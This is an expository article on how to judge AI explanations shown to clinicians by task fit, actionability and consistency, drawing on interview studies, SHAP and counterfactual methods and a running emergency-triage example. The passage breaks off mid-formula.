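# Judging AI explanations for clinicians by task fit, actionability and consistency

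## What do clinicians want from an explanation, and where do the three criteria come from?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians predictions, alerts or recommendations about a patient. Older tools mostly add up points on a published score, such as points for a fast pulse or low blood pressure, and a nurse can redo the sum by hand. Newer tools use machine learning to find statistical patterns in the records of past patients and apply them to the current one. With many of these models, nobody can directly see the reason for a prediction, so developers often show an explanation beside it, which is information meant to convey why the model produced that output. Most such explanations are post hoc, meaning a separate method computes them after the prediction. After interviewing ten clinicians in Toronto, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *What Clinicians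 Want* that an explanation should meet three criteria: domain-appropriate representation, potential actionability and consistency.

One of the situations they put to clinicians will serve as a running example. A 71-year-old man walks into an emergency department feeling tired and slightly sick. He looks well and chats with the triage nurse, who puts the chance that he will need admission at about 30%. His heart rate is 112. A triage model puts the chance at 70% and ranks him as high risk, ahead of people in the waiting room who look worse. (The age, pulse and percentages are illustrative, but the conflict between a well-looking patient and a high score comes from the interviews.) Triage nurses have only three to five minutes to weigh complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a 2026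 study from China. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, also from 2026, presents a research model of this sort, pairing predictions of admission at triage with explanations of the kind described next.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. For the man at triage, it could be a bar chart in which heart rate adds 30 percentage points to the estimate and age adds 20. The usual method is SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, a way from game theory to split a joint payoff fairly among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose the average is 20%, and the model would output 40% given only his heart rate, 30% given only his age, and 70% given both. Heart rate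 then adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after age. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is 30 points. The same calculation gives age 20 points. Adding both shares to the 20% average gives the prediction of 70%.

A model usually cannot run with missing inputs, so "only his heart rate" means filling in the other inputs with values from other patients and averaging the results. The shares describe the model's arithmetic and are not evidence that slowing the man's pulse would make him less ill.

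A saliency map does a similar job for images. If an imaging model flags pneumonia on the man's chest X-ray, the map is a heatmap over the patch of lung that most affected the output. A counterfactual explanation shows which changes to the inputs would have changed the prediction. For example, with a heart rate of 85, the model would have placed him in the middle group. A display of similar patients lists earlier cases that resemble his, perhaps four older people who came in tired with a fast pulse, along with their treatments and outcomes. An uncertainty display shows how firm the estimate is. His might be 70% with a plausible range of 45% to 85%, which is wide because the records held few people like him. The Toronto clinicians counted uncertainty as an explanation, though some researchers would not.

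### Trust, reliance and weight of advice

If the nurse looks at the bar chart and moves the man up the queue, she may still not trust the model. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is how far the system's advice changes her decisions. A nurse can doubt the model and still follow it because department rules require it, or think highly of it and change nothing because she already agreed.

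Researchers often measure reliance as weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from first estimate to advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The nurse first estimated 30%, and the model advised 70%. If she settles on 50%, the weight is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero.

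That number doesn't depend on whether the model was right. The nurse should have moved further toward the model's advice if the man has a serious infection, but kept her original judgment if he has indigestion. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgment and not when it is worse. The best-known failure is overreliance, which *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) describes as accepting the system's false alarms and false reassurances. An explanation that raises the average weight of advice could be increasing either appropriate reliance or overreliance.

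### The Toronto interviews

Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children to find out what future users would expect of a tool before one was introduced on the ward. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department. Half had finished their residency and the rest were still in it. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, starting with what the clinician understood by "explainability" and then turning to a hypothetical tool. The emergency clinicians heard the triage case. Those in intensive care imagined a model that recalculates, every few minutes, the probability of a cardiac arrest in the next few minutes, and that sounds an alarm for a patient they had not been worried about.

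The clinicians saw an explanation chiefly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues, whereas the usual concern in machine learning is understanding the model. They described first considering a prediction and then reconciling it with what they knew. They would tolerate a model that performed poorly on some patients if they could see why, for example because it had no access to part of the history. One junior intensive care clinician said that a number alone would influence a decision less than a number they understood. A senior emergency clinician said that an unexplained conflict between the model and the current protocol would make staff nervous.

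The paper sorts the requests into five classes. Clinicians repeatedly asked for feature importance, both for the individual patient and across patients, so that when they disagreed with the model they could compare the features it relied on with their own reasoning. They also wanted certainty scores, and some suggested showing only the results the model was very certain about, because they already had more alarms than they could attend to. In intensive care, they wanted temporal explanations that showed how the patient's state had changed to lead to the prediction. They also wanted what the paper calls transparent design, a model that works in a way similar to how they already assess evidence, though the senior clinician who wanted to know the equation added that too much detail would not help. They saw less use for examples of similar patients, which might help with a puzzling diagnosis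 but not when a decision is needed within minutes, and they pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways.

The interviewers partly prompted these requests. Their prepared questions listed model confidence, the most influential measurements and similar patients, all taken from the existing technical literature, and they asked clinicians which would be most useful. Counterfactuals do not appear in the published questions and did not become a separate class.

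### The three criteria

Tonekaboni and colleagues call the criteria "metrics", although none comes with a formula or a pass mark.

An explanation meets the criterion of domain-appropriate representation if it is "coherent with respect to the application task". It should not repeat what clinicians in that setting already know or make the model's behaviour harder to follow. In the paper's example, age may matter a great deal to the prediction, but highlighting it is useless if the follow-up is the same at every age. An alert about a patient already on the way to surgery may be equally unhelpful. For the man at triage, a bar chart topped by "age 71" would repeat what the nurse had already read on his form.

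Potential actionability means that an explanation should inform what the clinician does next, such as checking on the patient, ordering another blood test or giving a treatment. An explanation counts for less if it teaches the clinician about the model but doesn't change their work. Explanations should also be short and arrive in time. The paper therefore rules out counterfactuals and similar patients as explanations in intensive care when there is very little time to act. But it also counts making sense of the prediction as part of the follow-up, so almost any explanation a clinician finds helpful would qualify.

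Consistency requires first that "changes in model predictions should yield discernable changes in the explanation". The paper calls this property injective, a mathematical term for a mapping that never sends two different inputs to the same output, which is a stricter requirement than a visible change. Second, the explanation should be "invariant to underlying design variations" and change only with clinically relevant differences. The bars should therefore change if the man's pulse settles and his score drops from 70% to 35%, but not if the developers retrain the model from a different random starting point and his score stays at 70%. The paper leaves the question of how large a change must be to count to later, formal measures of consistency.

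Task fit and actionability come fairly directly from what clinicians said. The support for consistency comes from technical work outside medicine, in which Adebayo and colleagues, and Jain and Wallace, had found inconsistencies in popular explanation methods. No clinician quoted in the paper's appendix asks for consistent explanations, though the clinicians did want the tool's predictions to stay correct for their own patients.

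The study provides limited evidence for the criteria, and Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They interviewed ten people at one children's hospital, most of whom already knew clinical machine learning reasonably well, some of them from research. The participants were reacting to hypothetical tools. Nobody built explanations that met or failed the criteria to compare them, so the interviews cannot show that meeting the criteria raises trust, let alone improves care. Tonekaboni and colleagues were still studying the link to perceived usefulness and sustained use, and the criteria are best read as a well-informed proposal.

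### Which needs recur

Later interviewers have asked other clinicians similar questions, usually while showing them something more concrete. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025), in *Clinicians’ Voice*, interviewed eleven Dutch clinicians from fields including general practice and surgery. The participants compared a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual and a set of weighted rules, all for a toy example. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, used a real patient's laboratory values and a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Their fifteen German participants, mostly cardiologists, saw SHAP, counterfactuals and a short threshold rule.

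Clinicians commonly want to see which variables drove a prediction. Twelve of the fifteen in Germany ranked SHAP first, and the Dutch group also tended to prefer feature importance because they could understand it at a glance. Parsons and colleagues found the same wish in 13 of the 21 qualitative studies they reviewed. They also found that clinicians valued such explanations mainly for variables they could act on and had less use for age, which fits the Toronto example. However, the popularity of these explanations is weak evidence of their quality. Röber and colleagues report that two of the Dutch clinicians said they might prefer feature importance because they already knew it, and that another found such a simple account of a complex decision almost "not believable".

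Clinicians also repeatedly ask for trends over time. A cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that for several laboratory values the trajectory matters more than any single reading. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference among seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. Ten of the fourteen wanted timely, actionable data such as physiological trends instead of routine facts like length of stay. Six wanted the display to show how certain the prediction was and where it might be biased. The Dutch clinicians also wanted to know how certain predictions were, so that request has now come up in three countries.

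Clinicians had mixed reactions to counterfactuals and comparisons with similar patients. Some cardiologists liked seeing what would lower a patient's risk, but six of the fifteen misread the three hypothetical scenarios as a time series, and one warned that a colleague might order a needless transfusion to raise the haemoglobin figure. Comparisons with similar patients were better received in the review by Parsons and colleagues than in Toronto. One intensive care physician called the outcomes of different decisions in a similar case the most convincing reason to change course, which is hard to reconcile with the Toronto view that such comparisons have no place in intensive care. That physician was judging treatment recommendations for sepsis, not an alarm about an imminent cardiac arrest, so the usefulness of these comparisons may depend more on the task than on the ward.

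Clinicians also often want information about the model as a whole, which the three criteria barely cover. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts discussed what a user should be told. The clinicians wanted to know which groups the training data covered and which it left out, so they could judge whether it applied to their patient. About half of the clinicians Röber and colleagues interviewed raised the model's background without being asked about it. For the man at triage, this would mean knowing whether the model was trained on data from many people in their seventies, which a bar chart of his own inputs can't show.

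*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) is the same team's reanalysis of the same sixteen interviews, so the two papers count as one body of evidence. In the reanalysis, clinicians cared more about how to interpret an output and act on it than about the model's inner workings, and their needs varied with their role, experience and clinical context. Some experimented with the inputs, including one who described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the output changed, in effect a counterfactual test. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, and all worked in academic or specialist centres, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

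In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a 2025 interview study on computer-read electrocardiograms, most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as its accuracy was high. Several said there is no time in an emergency to reason about a computer's output. The Australian participants took a middle position, saying that explanations help most when a tool is new, with junior staff and in complex cases, and matter less once the tool has proved reliable.

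Clinicians still do not ask for consistency. Rahman and colleagues tested this fairly directly by showing participants explanations from two different methods for the same correct alert. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alert, while none of the three factors from the other method did. The mismatch did not greatly trouble participants as long as the alert was accurate, since they would examine the patient either way. But every alert in the exercise was accurate by design, so it could not show what effect a misleading explanation has when the alert is also wrong. Clinicians also don't usually see two explanations for the same alert. A triage nurse sees one bar chart and has no way of knowing that another method, or the same model retrained, would have produced a different one.

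## Does the explanation fit the clinical task?

Tonekaboni and colleagues describe domain-appropriate representation in one paragraph and expect most of the measurement to come from user studies. Their description combines several requirements that are easier to apply as four checks. Each item in the explanation should be relevant to the decision. The explanation should not repeat what the clinician already knows. The clinician should be able to read it correctly in the time available. It should not obscure how the model behaves. These checks can conflict, as the bar chart for the man at triage shows.

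### Hard cases for the four checks

Age is hard to judge by relevance. In the man's chart, it accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points between his prediction and the average. Suppose the department takes blood and records an electrocardiogram for every adult with an unexplained fast pulse. The age bar then changes nothing the nurse will do, so by Tonekaboni and colleagues' reasoning, the chart should omit it. But without it, the chart accounts for a score of only 50%, while the model's score is 70%. A nurse who doesn't add up the bars may conclude that his pulse explains the whole score. She also can't see that the model has raised an unusually fit 71-year-old's score because of his age. One compromise is a small bar labelled "other factors, +20" that she can open. Less relevant items would then take up less space, and she could still check the full list if she doubts the score.

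Repetition is hard to judge because clinicians complain about familiar content in one display and welcome it in another. In the heart failure interviews by Haas and colleagues, the short threshold rule included just two laboratory values. Ten of the fifteen participants found it too simple or of little added value, and one said, "I already knew that." The SHAP chart also gave the most weight to a value that participants expected, a blood marker of heart strain called NT-proBNP, but ten participants noted with approval that this explanation matched their own experience. The chart also showed other values, so participants could use the familiar marker to check the model and still learn something from the rest.

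Familiar facts had the same use in HIV care. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, watched sixteen staff at a South Carolina clinic try a prototype that displays a patient's risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer suppresses the virus. Prescribers, nurses and pharmacists in particular looked first for the viral load and the count of CD4 immune cells, the two numbers they use every day. If a designer removed these as redundant, the clinicians would lose their usual way of judging whether a prediction makes sense. Yet one participant saw no need for a risk score, because the viral load already served as one. Familiar facts are therefore worth showing when they help clinicians check the prediction, even though they add little new information.

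An explanation's usefulness also depends on who reads it. One cardiologist thought the two-value rule would be useful in a specialty they didn't know well. Mingels and colleagues found that clinicians value a tool for new insights that suit the context, while its developers prioritize performance figures. To test whether an explanation repeats what clinicians already know, developers could ask those on the ward to write down what they know about a patient before they read the explanation, then count how many of its items are new.

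Readability covers both speed and accuracy, and a display can have one without the other. Seven participants in the heart failure study thought the counterfactual table, with its many digits, took too long to read. The SHAP bars were quicker to read, but seven participants were unsure about some part of them, such as what a SHAP value is, even though the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation. The threshold rule was the quickest, but it placed the patient in a risk band of 67% to 100%, which one cardiologist said was too broad to show which patient to see first.

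Clinicians' ease-of-use ratings are not enough to show whether a display fits the task. Wu and colleagues' participants rated their prototype 4.69 out of 5 for being easy to learn, but its timeline numbered the visits instead of dating them, and some participants could not tell when a reading was taken. A better test would give the triage nurse ten seconds with the chart, then ask which input raised the score most and by how much.

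Clinicians are less able to check whether an explanation obscures the model than to apply the other checks. The HIV staff saw homelessness as a major reason for treatment to fail and wanted predictions to reflect it. If a model has no housing data, an explanation that mentions housing would match how the staff think about their patients, but it would misdescribe the model and make it look better informed than it is. The display should state that housing was not among the inputs, so that the clinician can allow for it. Adding housing data to the model might also improve its predictions.

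### Plausibility and faithfulness

People confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with clinicians' knowledge and reasoning, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output. Clinicians can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires tests on the model.

To see how they can differ, suppose the emergency department has two registration desks. Desk 2 is beside the ambulance bay, and most people who registered there in past years were very ill. A model trained on those records could learn to raise the score of anyone registered at desk 2. The man at triage walked in, but desk 1 was closed that morning, so he registered at desk 2. The table shows the four possible combinations.

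| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The chart puts heart rate first, and the model relied mostly on heart rate. | The chart puts heart rate first, but the model relied mostly on desk 2. |
| Implausible | The chart puts desk 2 first, and the model relied mostly on desk 2. | The chart puts desk 2 first, but the model relied mostly on heart rate. |

The nurse sees the same chart in both cells of the top row. If the model relied on the desk, only the implausible but faithful chart would reveal the error. An odd explanation gives the nurse a reason to look more closely, whether the model has made an error or found a real pattern that clinicians don't yet know about.

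This is why rewarding agreement with clinicians can favour explanations that hide a model's error. Suppose developers compare two explanation methods on 100 patients. The model relied on vital signs for 80 of them and on the desk for the other 20. The first method identifies this correctly every time, while the second always lists vital signs. Clinicians mark whether each explanation makes sense to them, and they approve 80 explanations from the first method and all 100 from the second. The developers therefore choose the second method, but its entire lead comes from the 20 patients for whom the nurse most needed a warning. A rating scale for relevance would have the same problem if the raters never learned what the model relied on.

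Clinicians test explanations by whether they agree with their own view. When Rahman and colleagues showed participants explanations from two methods for the same alert, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one because "it fits with my ground truth". Seven of the fourteen participants wanted explanations that fitted their mental model. Four described using a plausible explanation to reinforce or challenge their own view. This is a good use of a plausible explanation as long as it is also faithful.

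The heart failure interviews could not test what happens when an explanation exposes a fault, because two experienced cardiologists had already reviewed the patient case and the explanations for clinical plausibility, and each participant saw one example per method. Eleven of the fifteen participants said SHAP helped them trust the predictions, and nine said it conveyed something about their accuracy. But a SHAP chart doesn't show how often the model is right, and it would look just as orderly for a wrong prediction.

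*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and included false AI diagnoses. The physicians rated a box drawn around the suspicious area, combined with a written report, highest for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Across all explanation types tested, 50% of participants trusted false AI diagnoses. Good ratings for fit evidently do not guarantee that physicians will spot an error.

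### Agreement with a clinical protocol

Agreement with a written protocol is easier to measure than agreement with individual clinicians. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures of agreement with a protocol and tried them on a public dataset of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes. Their protocol's two rules predict diabetes for women with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126, and no diabetes for women with a BMI of at most 25 and a glucose level of at most 100. The rules make no prediction for anyone else.

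Their first measure, relative accuracy, concerns the predictions:

relative accuracy = patients classified correctly by both protocol and model / patients classified correctly by the protocol

If the protocol is right about 60 patients and the model is right about 54 of those, the relative accuracy is 54 / 60 = 0.9. Following the protocol would have avoided the model's errors on the other six. Ordinary accuracy can hide these errors, because the model may offset them by being right about patients whom the protocol misclassified or did not cover.

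Explanation similarity compares the model's reasons with the protocol's. The method extracts a set of if-then rules that approximate the model, then divides each input's range into intervals at the thresholds in the rules. It turns each rule into a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every interval the rule allows. The protocol's diabetes rule allows only the top BMI interval and the top glucose interval, which gives 001 001. Suppose the rule extracted from the model requires high glucose but allows any BMI, which gives 111 001. The two strings share two ones, and four positions have a one in at least one string, so the Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The method repeats this for each patient with the rules that apply to that patient, then averages the results.

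Sirocchi and colleagues compared a neural network trained only on data with one trained with the protocol as well. Overall performance was similar, but the second network had better relative accuracy and its explanations were closer to the protocol. Some of the gain in relative accuracy is unsurprising, because relative accuracy counts patients whom the protocol classified correctly, and the training gave such patients extra weight.

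Relative accuracy is the safer of the two measures because it counts agreement with the protocol only where the protocol was right. Explanation similarity is higher when an explanation resembles the protocol, even where the protocol was wrong about the patient. It also depends on extracted rules that only approximate the model. A high similarity score therefore indicates that an explanation is plausible, but a separate test is needed to show whether it is faithful to the model.

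### SHAP alone or with a clinical interpretation

Even a faithful SHAP chart leaves the clinician to work out what the bars mean for the patient. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested whether adding that interpretation helps. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each patient, saw the system's advice and then decided again. The advice came as a result only, a result with SHAP, or a result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each format covered six written cases, and the researchers varied the order between participants.

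The table gives the average scores. Trust and satisfaction each have a maximum of 40. The System Usability Scale is a standard ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| | Result only | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trust | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| System Usability Scale | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

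The rise in weight of advice is an improvement only where the advice was right, and neither the abstract nor the supplementary tables report whether any of it was wrong. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the added interpretation increased reliance on the advice, but doesn't establish that decisions improved.

It also cannot show which part of the interpretation had the effect. Each format adds to the previous one, so the form and amount of information change together. Participants may have responded to the medical reasoning, to having sentences to read, or to getting more material in support of the advice. Separating these effects would require at least two more versions: a clinical interpretation without the SHAP chart, and the SHAP values written as sentences with no medical reasoning. It would also help to include an interpretation that reads well but misdescribes the model,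 especially now that software can write fluent medical text.

The usability scores give only limited evidence that the full explanation made the system more readable. With it, participants found the system easier to use and were more willing to use it often (4.08 out of 5, up from 2.97). But their ratings of whether the system was unnecessarily complex or cumbersome barely changed.

Attitudes and behaviour also diverged in some groups. Among staff in surgical departments, average usability rose from 58 with the result alone to 69 with the full explanation, and trust rose from 25 to 31. Their weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among emergency staff, it rose from 0.43 to 0.83. The groups are small, so the contrast may not hold elsewhere, but it shows why asking clinicians whether they like an explanation can't replace measuring what they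 do with it.

### Content and format

Research on explanations should distinguish what an explanation contains from how it looks. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) separates content, such as feature importance or a counterfactual, from format, which can be text, a picture or both, and treats the user's interaction with the explanation as another element. The heart failure interviews compared a SHAP chart with a counterfactual table, so content and format changed at once. Some of SHAP's popularity there may therefore reflect a preference for bar charts. One cardiologist said, "In everyday practice, visualization beats text."

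Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the effect of an explanation's content from that of its format. They used QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk, with invented patients whose symptoms suggested cancer of the stomach or oesophagus. Some explanations used SHAP and others used a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which changes only one input to a healthy baseline value and records how much the predicted risk changes. Participants saw SHAP as a chart, and Occlusion-1 as either a chart or a list of sentences. They were either members of the general public or medical students. The researchers measured how well participants thought they understood the explanations and tested how well they actually did.

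Participants felt they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP and trusted it more when the researchers combined the results for Occlusion-1's two formats. But when they compared the formats separately, only the text version of Occlusion-1 was rated higher than the SHAP chart. The advantage seems to come mainly from the sentences. The experiment had no text version of SHAP, which would have shown whether sentences help as much with different content. The participants were also medical students, who have less practice than working clinicians. Clinicians might be quicker with charts.

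Both findings could be right, since the cardiologist was thinking of a quick look during a busy day, while the experiment used written cases in a survey. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* also reports a preference for SHAP among ten clinicians who judged predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. With so few participants and such different tasks, adopting either charts or text as a general rule would be unwise.

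An explanation that is easier to read can also be easier to misunderstand. In one example from Rago and colleagues' paper, the predicted cancer risk is 31.9%. According to the Occlusion-1 sentences, difficulty swallowing increased the risk by about 31 percentage points, age by 29 and indigestion by 22, with smaller amounts for other inputs. These changes add up to about 108 points, more than three times the entire risk. The calculation is correct, but several inputs matter most in combination, so removing any one of them produces a large drop, and the method counts their joint effect more than once.

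The same thing happens with the man at triage. If "removing" an input again means averaging over other patients, removing his heart rate lowers the score by 40 points and removing his age lowers it by 30. These changes total 70 points, although his score is only 50 points above average. His SHAP shares do add up to 50, because SHAP divides the joint effect between the inputs. Each sentence about Occlusion-1 is true and easy to read, but a nurse who treats the numbers as shares of the score will misunderstand the model. A sentence such as "these amounts overlap and do not add up" would help, though it would make the explanation longer.

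The right content also depends on the reader. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study that used clinical scenarios, compares physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that set out causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. An explanation that works for the nurse may therefore not suit the man himself. However, people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood, which is a particular concern with counterfactuals because some of the cardiologists misread them.

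### When should an explanation appear?

An explanation can also fail to fit the task if it appears at the wrong time. A developer could show it with every prediction, only when the clinician asks, or only when the clinician and the model disagree.

One participant in Wu and colleagues' HIV study doubted they would click for more information if the model's risk level matched their own impression of the patient, but would want to know why if the model indicated high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low. Checking the explanation only when they disagree with the model saves clinicians time and gives them the explanation when they have a decision to reconsider.

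The drawback is that the nurse and the model can agree and both be wrong. Suppose she also puts the man at high risk, but because he reminds her of a patient with sepsis, while the model does so because he registered at desk 2. Neither reason is good, but because they agree, she never opens the explanation that would have exposed the model's error.

Other HIV clinicians instead wanted explanations to help them decide what to do about a patient's risk, which is useful even when they agree with the score. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from lack of transport, they would work on that before the other problems. Another wanted to see how much homelessness contributed so that a social worker could look for housing. Hiding the explanation whenever the clinician agrees with the score would remove the part these clinicians most wanted to use.

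The heart failure interviews support a layered display. Eight of the fifteen participants wanted more than one type of explanation, and one suggested showing SHAP by default with counterfactuals a click away. This design suits varied work because some decisions need more detailed explanations than others. A nurse in Rahman and colleagues' study saw less need for a complex explanation when a tool assigns a bed than when it helps to diagnose pneumonia.

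Showing an explanation every time also takes up attention and may persuade people who should have stayed doubtful. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on research with primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

For triage, a sensible starting point would be to show the score with its largest one or two factors and keep the full chart behind a click. The chart could open automatically when the score conflicts with the urgency category the nurse has entered, so she wouldn't have to type in a separate estimate. Cases where the two agree would still need occasional checks to catch shared mistakes. The interviews can't confirm that this suggested design would work, because Haas and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both showed participants static displays, so the comments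 about clicking are predictions of what people would do.

Clinicians also may not study the chart even if it opens automatically. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked as they considered AI recommendations. The physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, and their ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not match how much they looked at it.

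## Does the explanation inform a next step?

A nurse can correctly understand an explanation in ten seconds and still do what she already planned to do. The actionability criterion is meant to identify such explanations, but Tonekaboni and colleagues apply it in the same way to every follow-up, from checking on the patient to starting a new treatment. It helps to separate the follow-ups, because an explanation that justifies checking on a patient may not justify starting a drug.

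It also helps to compare the explanation with the score alone. The staff have already noticed the man at triage because of his 70% score, so the bar chart is actionable only if it would lead them to act differently or sooner. This test is stricter than the original definition, which also counts making sense of the prediction as a follow-up.

### Grades of actionability

| Next step | What the explanation has to supply | For the man at triage |
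|---|---|---|
| Bedside check | Where to look | Retake his pulse by hand and look for signs of infection or bleeding |
| Choosing a test | Which causes are likely, and which test would tell them apart | Start with an electrocardiogram, or with blood tests for infection |
| Choosing a treatment | What the treatment would change for this patient | Give fluids, antibiotics or a drug for an abnormal heart rhythm |
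| Allocating a bed or a nurse | How his need compares with that of other patients | Use the last monitored bed, or seat him near the desk |

Even a weak explanation can justify a bedside check. The check takes a few minutes, and a chart that points to the wrong vital sign does limited harm as long as someone still checks the patient. Twelve of the fourteen intensive care clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed would use an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. But one senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", which suggests that the alert matters more than the explanation in prompting a bedside check.

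Treatment is at the other end, and a senior doctor in the same study trusted such a tool to list the patients to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose. Participants also thought explanations were often unnecessary for allocating beds, ordering routine blood tests and giving pain relief. But the Toronto emergency clinicians wanted explanations to help them allocate resources, because in their department "there are a thousand things going on at once". The two views are compatible if the stakes differ. Planning a bed for a patient who will probably move on Thursday is easy to undo, but moving the man up the queue makes somebody else wait.

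Whether an explanation informs a next step also depends on the reader's role. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards. After working through five cases, physicians rated explanations as more important than they had before, while nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow protocols that an explanation is less likely to alter. If a protocol fixes the response to a score of 70%, even a good explanation of that score cannot change what the nurse does.

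### A true explanation that changes nothing

Suppose the alert is for a ward patient on her twelfth day in hospital, and the top bar is "length of stay". The bar may be faithful to the model, and it is informative, since patients who stay longer do have more complications. But a nurse responding to the alert can't change how long the patient has already stayed, and would make the same checks on day three. A senior nurse told Rahman and colleagues that this link was well understood and didn't necessarily add value, while the physiological variables definitely did. Such explanations may be common. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023), length of stay was the top contributor in 40% of one model's correctly predicted cases.

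The same bar could be useful to someone making a different decision, such as a coordinator looking for patients whose discharge has stalled. It could also stand for something the nurse can act on, such as a urinary catheter that has been in for eleven days. But if the model has no catheter data, the display can't list the catheter as a reason for the score and could only show a separate reminder to check for one.

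Length of stay might change the nurse's plans in one way. If it outweighs every vital sign, she may conclude that nothing acute happened overnight and see this patient later. That change would be good only if the model had recent vital signs and used them properly.

### Attributions and treatment effects

The treatment row of the table needs information that a feature attribution doesn't contain. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal attribution score, contrasts the two quantities. SHAP divides up this difference:

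model's prediction for the patient − average prediction = f(x) − f_base

A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know a different one:

average effect on patients like this one = E[Y(treated) − Y(untreated) | X = x]

Here f is the model, x is the patient's inputs and Y is the patient's outcome. Only the first line includes f, and only the second includes Y.

A feature's effect on the model's prediction and its effect on the patient can even have opposite signs. Vasopressors, for example, are drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Suppose 40% of patients on a high dose die, compared with 10% of otherwise similar-looking patients who don't get the drug. A model trained on those records learns to predict a risk 30 percentage points higher for patients on the drug, and a SHAP chart may put the dose at the top. But doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients. If 60% of them would have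 died without it, the drug lowers their risk by 20 points, and a doctor who stopped it to bring down the score would raise their risk of death.

This is a realistic worry in sepsis, organ failure set off by the body's response to an infection. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, counted 64 studies with explanations, most commonly from SHAP and related methods. The top predictors were often clinically plausible, but several, including vasopressor dose and lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen), may reflect how ill the patient already is or what doctors have already done. Few studies showed how the explanations would change clinicians' behaviour.

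Researchers also misread attributions as facts about what would happen if an input changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists statements from published papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. That is wrong even as a description of the model. The man's heart rate of 112 accounts for 30 points compared with other patients' heart rates, but a rate of 113 wouldn't necessarily add 30 more.

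*CAS* sets out the extra assumptions needed to estimate a treatment effect. Researchers have to define the treatment precisely and have records of similar patients who did and didn't get it. The two groups must not differ in any unrecorded way that affects the outcome. Randomised trials are designed to meet this last condition, but hospital records rarely meet it because doctors don't always write down their reasons for choosing a treatment.

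However, a marker is often enough to justify a bedside check or a test. High lactate, for example, is a good reason to look for its cause, even though lowering the lactate is not the goal. So a SHAP chart can reasonably help clinicians decide what to investigate, even though it is a bad basis for choosing what to treat.

### Counterfactuals as a search for the smallest change

Counterfactual explanations seem closer to a plan, since they show what would have to be different. Software finds them by solving an optimisation problem:

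minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < τ and x′ ∈ F(x)

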